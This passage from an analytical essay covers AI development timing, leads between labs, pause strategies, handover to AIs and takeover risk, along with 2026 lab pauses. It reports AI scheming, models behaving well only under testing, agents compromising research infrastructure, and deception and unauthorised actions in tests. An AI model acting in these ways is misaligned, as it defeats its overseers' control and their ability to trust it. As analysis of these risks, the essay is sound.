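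Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. These are personal estimates, and they differ from the formula's results. With ten years and a mean delay of twelve months, the formula gives the leader less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. A 7% risk makes more sense if alignment might be so hard that a decade isn't enough, or if something other than lack of time can go wrong. Under Plan D, the 55% chance of avoiding takeover with almost no lead suggests that alignment might take little extra time, or that misaligned systems might not manage to take over.

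Plan A also comes with a large investment in safety, while Plan D depends on a handful of people, so the fall in risk from 45% to 7% isn't due only to the longer lead.

Although Plan A has by far the lowest risk, Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, which puts much of the responsibility on AI companies' staff and leaders. That makes sense if the political will for Plan A is unlikely. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the forecasters behind the AI 2027 scenario, including Greenblatt, have since developed the more ambitious Plan A and published it as a positive vision of their own.

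Christiano's point that the best research target depends on institutions applies here too. A method that adds eighteen months to development could be very useful under Plan A, but a company following Plan C would do better with a less reliable one that takes six weeks.

### How large the leads are now

Leads between companies have become shorter. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capabilities index for about a year after its release in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 had the next longest spell at the top, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model stayed there for about seven weeks.

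Seven weeks may not be how long a company could stop without losing its lead, because the true lead between companies is hard to infer from a ranking of models. A model can lose first place to a better one from its own developer, so a company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and a company may have a stronger one that it hasn't released.

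Estimates of the American lead over China are mostly longer. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. In April 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Inc. Russia.

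Epoch AI reports that since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, however, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. The two figures can differ because the best score rises unevenly, so a gap in points gives only a rough idea of the gap in time.

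The gap also varies by skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured only hacking and related abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* repeats the six-to-seven-month figure as if it covered capability in general. The article also cites a September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It suggests the gap could grow to nine months because the United States has restricted rented access to advanced chips and American companies have made their models harder to copy through distillation (training a new model on an existing one's output).

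Some reports describe almost no gap. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models were 3% behind in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash had scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test, against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead in March.

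The estimates in months, most of which fall between four and eight, are a better guide to the length of a lead than percentages like these, which don't measure it. On a test where the best models already score highly, a difference of two points could represent a few weeks of work or most of a year. The percentages also depend heavily on the test. On another index, Tom's Hardware gave the leading American model a score of 65 in late November and the leading Chinese model 47, which is 28% lower.

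A gap in months shows how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, but the lead depends on how fast the follower would move if the leader stopped. A follower that learns by copying the leader's models would slow down once there was nothing new to copy, so the lead would be longer than the gap. A follower with plenty of chips and ideas of its own might catch up in less time than the gap suggests. Qian argues that a shortage of chips holds China back. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into computing, and an American slowdown wouldn't supply them.

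The chance of success also depends heavily on which rival the leader has to worry about. If the leader is roughly seven weeks ahead of other American companies, the formula with a mean delay of twelve months gives a 13% chance of success. If a common rule slowed all the American companies together, the relevant lead would be the one over China, and a lead of seven months would give 44%. The rule would raise the chance of success without improving any company's technology or speeding up any alignment method.

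Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a bigger lead was always better. Qian thinks this view comes more from anxiety about losing a race than from measured capabilities, and that it could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

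The lead required depends on how much delay alignment causes. In the exponential example, if the mean delay is 12 months, the lead must be about 8 months for an even chance of success and about 28 months for a 90% chance. If research cut the mean delay to 6 months, the required leads would fall to about 4 and 14 months. A 7-month lead would then give a better than even chance of success, but a government that insisted on a 90% chance would need about twice that lead.

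## How the timing of development changes the risk of misalignment

Alignment and timing are linked even without a race. A developer with no rivals can spend as long on alignment as it likes, but it still has to decide when to take its risks, and the best time depends on how quickly alignment research is progressing.

A developer makes three choices about timing: when takeoff begins, how fast it goes, and when any pause happens. Suppose three projects reach superintelligence at the start of 2034. One begins takeoff in 2028 and develops steadily for six years. Another begins in 2033 and takes one year. The third begins in 2030 and pauses for two years halfway through. They finish on the same day, but they differ in how long they had to prepare, how long they could study powerful systems, and how long they were exposed to dangerous ones. A proposal to "slow AI down" could mean any of these schedules,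 which carry different levels of risk.

### The danger of waiting and the danger of moving

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition, from step risk, which comes from making a transition. For a family camped below a cliff that sheds rocks, the danger of being hit is a state risk that grows with every night, and the climb out is a step risk. Waiting for better ropes makes the climb safer but exposes the family to falling rocks for longer.

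For AI, the step is training or launching a more capable system. State risk includes dangers that have little to do with AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which an aligned superintelligence might help prevent. It also includes the danger from AI systems already in use.

The risk that AI adds each year grows with its capability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) judged that systems like GPT-3 weren't capable enough to threaten humanity's existence. A dangerous system might need to understand the world broadly enough to carry out complex long-term plans or invent powerful technologies. If so, a year with GPT-3 added almost nothing to the risk from AI, but a year with a system close to superintelligence could add a lot. We can infer little from the judgment about GPT-3 about the models of 2026, some of which have already broken into an outside company.

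### A rule for when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, credits a minimalist model of this trade-off to Binder, who published it in 2021. The developer can launch superintelligence whenever it likes. An aligned launch ends all other dangers and an unaligned one ends humanity. Let h be the background hazard per year and r the chance that a launch today would go wrong. If the developer waits T years, the chance that everything goes well is

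e^(−hT) × (1 − r(T)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of a successful launch. Suppose safety research reduces r at a constant rate k. In a short period, waiting lowers the first factor at the proportional rate h and raises the second at the proportional rate k·r/(1 − r). Waiting is worthwhile while the gain is larger than the loss, so the developer should launch when

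k·r/(1 − r) = h, which means r = h/(h + k).

The table below starts with a launch risk of 20%, which falls at 10% a year.

| Background hazard a year | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that all goes well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 30 years | 1% | 96% |
| 1% | 8 years | 9% | 84% |
| 2.5% or more | None | 20% | 80% |

A developer should therefore accept less alignment risk when the world is safer. If governments cut the background hazard from 1% to 0.1% a year, the developer should wait 22 years longer and insist on a launch about nine times safer. A developer who ignored the background hazard and followed the 30-year plan when the hazard was 1% would have only a 73% chance of success, which is worse than launching immediately.

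The formula for the acceptable risk doesn't include the starting risk. If researchers discover a method that halves the starting risk from 20% to 10%, the developer should launch about seven years sooner, and the risk at launch would still be 1% or 9%. The discovery is still valuable because launching sooner shortens the exposure to other dangers.

The rule also depends on whose survival the developer considers. A government that fears defeat in a nuclear war faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole, since humanity could outlive that government. The government could rationally launch an AI at a 9% risk when everyone else would be better off waiting until the risk fell to 1%.

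The model overstates the benefit of superintelligence by assuming that an aligned launch removes every other danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argued that people could still face new weapons and would-be dictators even if AI systems were aligned. If a successful launch removed only half of the background hazard, there would be less reason to hurry. The rule also doesn't account for future changes in the rate of safety progress. If safety research was about to speed up after a slow decade, a developer following the rule could launch just before the improvement arrived.

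### Counting ordinary deaths as the cost of delay

Bostrom applies similar reasoning to the lives of people who exist today. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He takes a person-affecting view, which counts the interests of existing people but leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent. He doesn't claim that this view is all of ethics, and he leaves the view that counts future generations for later work.

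He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. If a successful launch gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching now raises life expectancy if (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40, where r is the risk of extinction, so any risk below about 97% is acceptable. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%.

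Even if launching now is better than never launching, it may still be much worse than launching in five years. The best delays below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Safety progress means the share of the remaining risk that researchers remove each year.

| Safety progress a year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
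| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 5.9 months | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If the initial risk is 50% and researchers remove 1% of it each year, waiting a year reduces it only to 49.5%, while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes. If researchers remove 99% a year, the risk falls to 0.5% after one year, so waiting longer can't gain much. Long delays make sense at intermediate rates, where progress is fast enough to be worth waiting for but too slow to finish quickly.

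A planner therefore can't conclude that the launch should be later just because alignment work is going badly. If the work is hardly progressing at all, rather than progressing slowly, a delay is useful only if something else changes, such as the number of researchers or the methods they try.

Bostrom's rule is nearly the same as Binder's. If m₀ is the annual death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one, he launches when the risk has fallen to

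(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Since m₁ is tiny, this is almost h/(h + k), with h set to the ordinary death rate of 2.5% a year instead of the background hazard. Most of the apparent urgency comes from this substitution. With a 50% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, the launch date under Bostrom's rule is after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%. Under Binder's rule, with a 0.1% annual chance of extinction from other causes, it is after about 38 years, at a risk of about 1%. The two rules use the same assumptions about alignment research but differ in what they count as a loss.

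Some of the results also depend on how people value their own futures. With an initial risk of 50% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best choice in the basic version of the model is to launch immediately. If people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it, the best delay is 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best choice is once more to launch immediately. If people also moderately dislike gambling with their lifespan, the best delay is 4.4 years. At 10% annual progress, the same changes move the best delay only between 6.7 and 11.3 years. The model is therefore better evidence about the direction of these effects than about the right launch date.

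### Hurrying first and pausing later

In the model so far, the developer could launch at any time and safety research progressed at a constant rate. Bostrom then separates the period before artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area) from a deliberate pause between having AGI and deploying it widely. Before AGI, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will also work on AGI. Once it exists, they can test the real system, watch how it fails and use it to help with their research.

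He expects this to produce a burst of progress that soon fades. In one scenario, researchers remove risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. A launch risk of 20% falls to about 14% in the first 3.6 months, to 10.5% over the next year, and only to about 8% over the following five years. The best pause is 1.3 years, which ends just as the rate drops to 5% a year.

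If the developer can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, it may do best to hurry there and then pause, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the risk is 20% now, AGI is five years away, and safety research would remove 5% of the risk each year until then. In the model, the best schedule would be to get AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years.

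The advice depends on the burst of progress, for which he gives a plausible argument but no measurements. Having the real system helps only if researchers can get accurate results from studying it. A system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could make the early months look much more productive than they were. Hurrying also leaves less time for preparation, and a pause of 1.3 years may not make up for that. A new oversight body, for example, might need several years to recruit staff and establish its authority, however good the AI is.

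The best pause also depends on how dangerous the wait is. If powerful AI doubled the death rate before launch, for example by helping people make biological weapons, the best pause at an initial risk of 20% would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. If anti-ageing medicine arrived without superintelligence and cut the death rate to the level expected after a successful launch, the best pause at an initial risk of 80% would rise from 6.3 years to 18 years. So a medical breakthrough unrelated to alignment could change the acceptable alignment risk.

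### Letting the evidence set the date

A developer that commits to a fixed date doesn't use what it learns during the pause. In Bostrom's version with safety tests, the developer doesn't know whether its system starts with a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% chance of causing a catastrophe, and considers each equally likely. The developer tests the system every time safety work has removed another fifth of the risk. A system with a risk of r fails a test with probability r, so a very dangerous system usually fails and a fairly safe one usually passes.

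The average risk is 50% at the start and 40% by the first test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24% and a failure raises it to about 64%. The two results would justify very different decisions, although one pass is not enough to show that the system is safe.

Testing can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, it lengthens the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because the developer no longer holds back systems that are probably safe. In both cases, testing improves the outcome the developer expects, judged by its own standard.

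A developer with useful tests should therefore adopt a policy of launching if the results are good enough and otherwise continuing to work, instead of choosing a launch date. Alignment researchers and the people responsible for timing could agree on that policy years in advance, but they couldn't carry it out separately, since each test result affects the launch decision. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on them.

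### How a pause can backfire

Even a pause of the right length can do harm if the developer or the government handles it badly. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would be useful. A rule could add paperwork without reducing the danger. A pause also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, including some that better AI might have reduced.

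Pausing development can also create an overhang, a stock of unused chips and algorithms that makes progress very fast when development resumes. For example, if a government bans large training runs for five years but chip factories keep working, the first developer to restart may have far more computing power than it would have had at the same stage without the ban. The world would also have missed five years of experience with intermediate systems.

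Some pauses might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who wants to swim but keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger is vivid and the benefits are distant, so the developer postpones it again. Pressure from rivals would normally prevent this, so it is a particular problem for a developer that has none. A policy that specifies in advance which test results are good enough would help, because the developer would then need a reason to delay further.

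His list is long and plausible, but it doesn't include probabilities, and he recognises that a call for a pause can also have good side effects, such as more money for safety research. The list is a good reason to design a pause carefully, but it doesn't show that pauses usually do more harm than good.

### Who gets a say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the premise of Bostrom's analysis, which leaves out the people in the far future to whom Bostrom's earlier work gave great weight. Häggström thinks this invites a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Readers may conclude that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can reply that he only worked out what follows from one ethical view.

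Häggström also points out that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. He himself cares about future generations, and doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent, but Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to give it before anyone takes such a gamble.

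In Bostrom's defence, he states in the title and early in the paper that he considers only existing people, and he says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. It is reasonable to study one ethical view at a time. But the restriction greatly affects the answer, as the difference between 9.4 and 38 years shows, and readers can remember a slogan about moving swiftly more easily than the assumption behind it.

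Even limited concern for future generations would justify a much longer delay. Suppose people were willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those generations. In Bostrom's basic model, with a 50% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, the latest acceptable launch would then move from 9.4 years to nearly 20, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

The consent objection would remain even if everyone agreed on the numbers, just as a surgeon who is right about the odds still has to ask the patient. Bostrom's analysis suggests that people would disagree about when to launch, since those who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch than those who are young and comfortable. Choosing a launch date is therefore partly a governance question, even for a developer that has no rivals and excellent alignment researchers.

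### Danger during the takeoff itself

Binder and Bostrom both put the risk of misalignment into a single launch. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, spreads it over the whole takeoff. The paper is mainly about competing laboratories, but it builds on a model of one developer. That developer's capability, F, rises from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The hazard per month is

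λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The letters h and k have new meanings here. The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having a system of capability F in use, and it continues even if development stops. The step hazard is k(F) × dF/dt, where k(F) is the danger of each unit of new capability and dF/dt is how fast capability is rising, so this hazard is zero during a pause. S is the stock of safety knowledge. The factor e^(−S) reduces both hazards at every later level of capability, and each unit of S cuts them to about 37% of what they would otherwise have been.

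Adding up λ over the takeoff gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's main example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe, with state and step hazard contributing equally. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last three months, when capability rises fastest. A year of safety research adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the later hazard by 64%. Several of these figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

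Slowing down has two opposite effects in this model. The developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months at each level. Gan calls the net effect the "value of a month", which is how much cumulative hazard the developer avoids by making the takeoff one month longer. If x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, then

value of a month = (increase in H from a small rise in x)/(months saved by that rise).

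At full speed the value is 8.3% a month, so slowing takeoff slightly reduces cumulative hazard by 0.083 per extra month. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 75%, one extra month lowers it by about two percentage points.

Delay can also increase the risk. Suppose every level of capability is equally dangerous per month and training itself adds no danger. The total risk then depends only on how long the takeoff lasts, and slowing it down just adds dangerous months at the end. Safety research can make those months less dangerous, but never safer than skipping them. Delay helps only if it lets the developer face some later, larger danger with more knowledge.

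### Where a pause should fall

Gan's equation gives a simple test for a pause. Let s be the amount of safety knowledge that researchers gain each month. A short pause reduces the hazard still ahead by s times its size for each month it lasts, but it adds a month of state hazard at the current level. If development later resumes at its old speed, a pause lowers the total risk only if

s × (cumulative hazard still ahead) > current state hazard per month.

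The table applies this test to Gan's figures for a one-year pause, assuming state and step hazard are equal at every level. Gan doesn't report figures for the two later pauses, but his parameters are enough to calculate them.

| Start of the pause | Hazard avoided per month, at first | State hazard per month, at first | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | – | – | 75% |
| Start of takeoff | 0.119 | 0.002 | 40% |
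| Halfway up the capability scale, month 15 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 67% |
| Four fifths of the way up, month 17 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 94% |

At the start, the pause is very useful because almost all the danger lies ahead and the existing system does little harm. Late in the takeoff, stopping is much worse than finishing because a month of pause at first adds nearly five times as much hazard as it avoids. The year-long pause at the halfway point helps only if safety researchers learn at more than about 60% of the rate Gan assumes. If they learned nothing during that year, the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 87%.

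This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause to come late. The main reason for the difference is that Bostrom's system is undeployed during the pause and adds no danger of its own, whereas Gan's system stays in use at its full capability. A faster rate of learning doesn't explain the difference, because Gan's 64% a year throughout the takeoff is close to the 70% that Bostrom assumes for the first few months after AGI.

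So when to pause depends partly on whether the developer can keep a powerful system safely. Suppose the developer could remove 90% of the state hazard during the late pause by locking the system away and running it only for tightly controlled experiments. The chance of catastrophe would then be 70% instead of 94%, slightly better than not pausing. The people who schedule a pause therefore need to know whether the technical methods of confinement work.

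### Starting early and going slowly

The same model helps assess the view that an early but gradual takeoff is safest. Supporters of this view want researchers to have as long as possible to work with systems close to the dangerous ones, because they learn most from those. An early start also leaves less time for unused chips to accumulate, and a gradual takeoff would soften the sudden peak in safety work that Cotton-Barratt described.

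In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months whatever the developer does, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. If the developer delays the start by a year and then uses all its chips, the takeoff lasts about 11 months instead of 18. It finishes only five months later than it otherwise would, and researchers have nearly seven fewer months with the systems that matter most.

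The postponement could still lower the chance of catastrophe, but with Gan's other figures unchanged, the extra year's research would have to cut the later hazard by about 30%. Bostrom's scenarios assume that safety research before AGI removes 5% or 10% of the risk each year, which would make the early start better. Someone who expected present research to remove half the risk in a year should prefer to wait.

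However, the calculation assumes that a late takeoff must be fast. A developer without rivals could start late and leave most of its chips idle, which would give it both the extra year of preparation and a gradual takeoff. The case for starting early is therefore much weaker if a developer or government could reliably control the pace later.

An early start also doesn't guarantee a gradual finish. In Gan's 18-month takeoff, it takes about 15 months to get halfway up the capability scale and only three to do the rest, because better systems speed up the research. A project could spend more than a year learning from fairly manageable systems and then have only weeks with the most dangerous ones. Going slowly near the end would give researchers more time with those systems, but it would also add months of state hazard. It would be a good choice only if researchers could control the systems and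 were still learning quickly from them.

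## What the leading project does with its lead

The leading project has to decide when and how to use its lead. The most detailed advice is an alignment roadmap that supplements the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario is a recommendation to governments, but the roadmap is for a company that can't count on their help, as in Greenblatt's Plan C. The roadmap assumes that a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead. The company's leaders would slow down for several months to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but they lean towards going ahead and would accept a large risk for a better chance of winning.

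The roadmap calls itself a very rough draft and compares itself to internal research notes. It says that even if a company followed it, a takeover by misaligned AI would arguably be the most likely outcome, because so short a lead doesn't leave time for enough safety work. It also predicts that real companies will act much less reasonably. The roadmap is advice for making the best of a bad position, so a company couldn't cite it as evidence that a few months are enough.

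One online summary of the roadmap separates a "macro plan" from a "safety strategy". The macro plan covers how long to keep building more capable systems, when to pause and when to hand over. The safety strategy covers the technical work of making AIs aligned and getting good safety research out of them. According to the summary, the two are not independent, because the decisions to pause and to hand over depend heavily on how the safety work is going.

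### Four phases

The roadmap divides the takeoff into phases according to what AI can do. The first, preparation, lasts until AI roughly triples the research labour available to the company. Until then, AIs are too weak to be a major threat to humanity's existence or to transform safety research.

In the second phase, AIs become capable enough that scheming (pretending to go along with their developers while working against them) could do serious damage. They can also greatly speed up the most important safety work, so the company tries to limit the danger while getting its AIs to do that work as well as they can.

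In the third phase, the pause, the company stops improving its AIs' general capabilities and spends most of its lead on alignment and preparing for handover. In the fourth phase, after handover, AIs build and align their own successors, deal with outside dangers and make the strategic decisions, so the people in the company no longer need an overall strategy of their own.

The company should also use its AIs to gain more time, especially in the second and third phases. The AIs could develop technology that lets countries check each other's compliance with an agreement, or produce demonstrations of danger that make governments more willing to make sacrifices for a delay. The roadmap lists weapons research as an option, but notes that it is obviously dangerous and that misaligned AIs might seize the weapons. If any of this works, the length of the lead depends partly on how much the company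 can trust its AIs, since it wouldn't want a scheming AI to design the system that verifies a treaty.

### Why the pause comes just before handover

By default, the company should pause once its AIs are capable enough that, if aligned, they could take over human work, including at least AI research and the technical safety work that goes with it. An AI can be this capable and still be badly misaligned, so the company needs the pause to find out whether it can trust its AIs, and to fix them if it can't.

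The main reason to wait so long before pausing is that more capable AIs make each month of the pause more productive. Suppose a company can pause for four months. If it stops when AI doubles the speed of safety research, it gets the equivalent of eight months of unaided work, compared with forty if it waits until AI makes the research ten times faster. Researchers can also learn more from systems that are closer to the ones they are worried about.

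This argument depends on the company being able to reach the threshold without a disaster. In the example based on Gan's model, a late pause helped only if the developer could confine its system safely. The roadmap similarly assumes that good control methods keep the risk fairly low before the threshold compared with after it. If they don't, the system doing the forty months of research may be sabotaging it.

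A company with a large lead could justify an earlier pause if it would still have enough time for a second one at the threshold, though the authors think this is unlikely with a lead of twelve months or less. A company whose control methods are about to fail also has an obvious reason to pause early. Even then, the authors think a company with a short lead should usually accept some risk of losing control early on, because the time it saves will do more good just before handover. This is a judgment that they don't support with probabilities.

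Poor security can also be a reason to slow down early. Suppose American companies coordinate well with each other but can't protect their models and methods, and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaks. When the Americans slow down, there is less to steal, so China slows down too. An early slowdown then uses up almost none of their lead, and the American companies could go as fast as China would on its own. If the American companies improved their security, Chinese companies would depend less on leaks, and an early slowdown would use up more of the lead.

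Other changes would push the pause later. If researchers were confident that a method prevented scheming even in AIs well above the threshold, but hadn't finished preparing for handover, more capable AIs might help them finish. More capable AIs might also help if the AIs' abilities were limiting the research. The authors doubt that this will be the main limit. They expect humans to be the bottleneck, because people would have to understand the AIs' results before relying on them, and smarter AIs would spend much of their time waiting. In a company whose leaders refuse to stop, the safety team may have to wait for more capable systems and do some basic preparation then.

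The date of the pause and the technical work depend on each other under the earlier test for independence of choice. A breakthrough in preventing scheming could delay the pause, and a failure of control could move it earlier, even if no rival changed its plans.

### Keeping some time for after handover

The company shouldn't use its whole lead on the pause, because alignment work continues after the company hands control to AIs. Those AIs have to build more capable successors and make them safe too. If the handover happens on the day a rival catches up, the AIs will have to work as hastily as humans would have, or fall behind.

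For example, suppose a company has a six-month lead and has to fix the length of its pause, x months, in advance. The work before handover takes an average of four months, and the AIs then need an average of one more month to make their successors safe. If both times follow the exponential distribution from the earlier examples, the chance of finishing both in time is

P(success) = (1 − e^(−x/4)) × (1 − e^(−(6 − x))).

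| Length of the pause | Lead left at handover | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 4 months | 39% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 55% |
| 5 months | 1 month | 45% |
| 6 months | None | 0% |

The best pause is about four months. If better alignment methods halved the average time needed before handover, the chance of success would rise from 55% to 76%, but the best pause would be only about eleven days shorter. Alignment progress can therefore greatly affect the chance of success while barely changing the best schedule, and a planner who was somewhat wrong about alignment research would still choose nearly the right one. A real company could do better by ending the pause when the work is done, but only if it can tell when that is.

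The roadmap sets a demanding standard for handover, a "basin of good deference" in which the AIs are aligned, wise and competent enough that their successors will be more so. An AI could miss this standard without scheming. It might want to help but be much better at building powerful systems than at making them safe, which is close to Wei Dai's worry about AI speeding up some kinds of research more than others. So the company has to make its AIs both aligned and good at safety work relative to their other abilities.

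The paper recommends handing over promptly once AIs meet the standard, because they would by then be more competent than humans at managing the takeoff and could work much faster. It predicts that companies will probably scale up too quickly and then, wanting to keep humans involved, hand over too late. Control may then slip away as events move too fast for people to follow. The paper argues that it's safer to measure when AIs cross each threshold and then transfer responsibility deliberately.

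### Stopping and letting rivals pass

The company could also give up its lead completely, which the roadmap calls "self immolation". It would stop making more capable systems, let its rivals overtake it and put all its resources into safety. Later, it could give its methods to whichever company handed over to AI. Giving up so much would also be a convincing sign to governments and competitors that the company took the danger seriously.

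One objection is that the rival might not use the methods, or might use them badly. The authors think this could be right, but they warn that companies should be suspicious of such a convenient argument for staying ahead. They consider it quite plausible that stopping will look like the obviously moral choice in hindsight, but they think companies are very unlikely to stop, because chief executives will push to keep them in front.

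Whether stopping would help depends on the alignment tax. In the earlier exponential example, a company with a three-month lead and an average alignment delay of twelve months had a 22% chance of success. Suppose stopping gave it a 50% chance of finding a method before its rival needed one. Stopping would be the better choice if the rival was more than 44% likely to use the method properly. That seems possible if the method adds a week's delay and much less likely if it adds a year's. Research that shortens this delay could therefore strengthen the case for dropping out of the race, even though it also improves the company's chances of winning safely.

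The roadmap also considers using AI to create detailed emulations of human brains, which could manage the takeoff at AI speed. Its authors guess, but are very uncertain, that this would take three to five years of enormous effort, even with help from powerful AIs. That is far longer than the lead of the company they have in mind.

### A pause that depends on the lead

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it included a similar judgment about leads. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic expects to have as its models become more capable. The company had previously pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

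This explicitly gives up independence of choice, since the same alignment failure could lead the company to pause when it is far ahead and to keep developing when it isn't. The reasoning is similar to that behind the condition D ≤ L, which says a careful company shouldn't stop for longer than its lead. Avoiding a promise that the company would probably break under pressure also has some value.

But the condition removes the commitment when the race is close, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The definition of "significant" matters a lot, because models have recently held the top position so briefly that a company could argue it hardly ever has a significant lead. Companies also know more about their own unreleased models than about anybody else's, and have a commercial interest in concluding that their lead is too small for them to stop.

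### What developers did in 2026

Later in the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had to make real decisions of this kind.

| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Length | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training, July and August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face, followed by concern about the hacking ability of its new model, Astra | Two weeks for models close to release, longer for the largest run | Smaller runs resumed first, and the largest on 28 August |
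| Anthropic pauses some training, announced 31 August | Claude's unauthorised actions during tests | Several weeks | Other training continued |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited access to the internet | 11 days | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Deception and unauthorised actions in tests | 50 days until a replacement came out | OpenAI kept the underlying model for more training |
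| Anthropic delays its next model, November | No incident, according to the company | At least six weeks | Training due to begin in January |

OpenAI's first pause began as an emergency measure on 20 July, when it shut down a service used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then decided case by case what could restart. Almost any company would shut down a compromised system, so the shutdown itself is weak evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up speed for alignment.

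The longer restrictions are better evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards. The pause covered the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while researchers looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. If that hold began with the shutdown on 20 July, it lasted 39 days.

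OpenAI also delayed Astra because of hacking risks. On 7 August, it decided that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. It kept many Astra training and testing jobs on hold until they met stricter security standards. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack alone.

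A pause can also interrupt alignment research, which often needs the same models and computers as other research. OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure systems first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety. If safety work had not been given priority, a two-week stop might have delayed alignment research as much as capabilities research.

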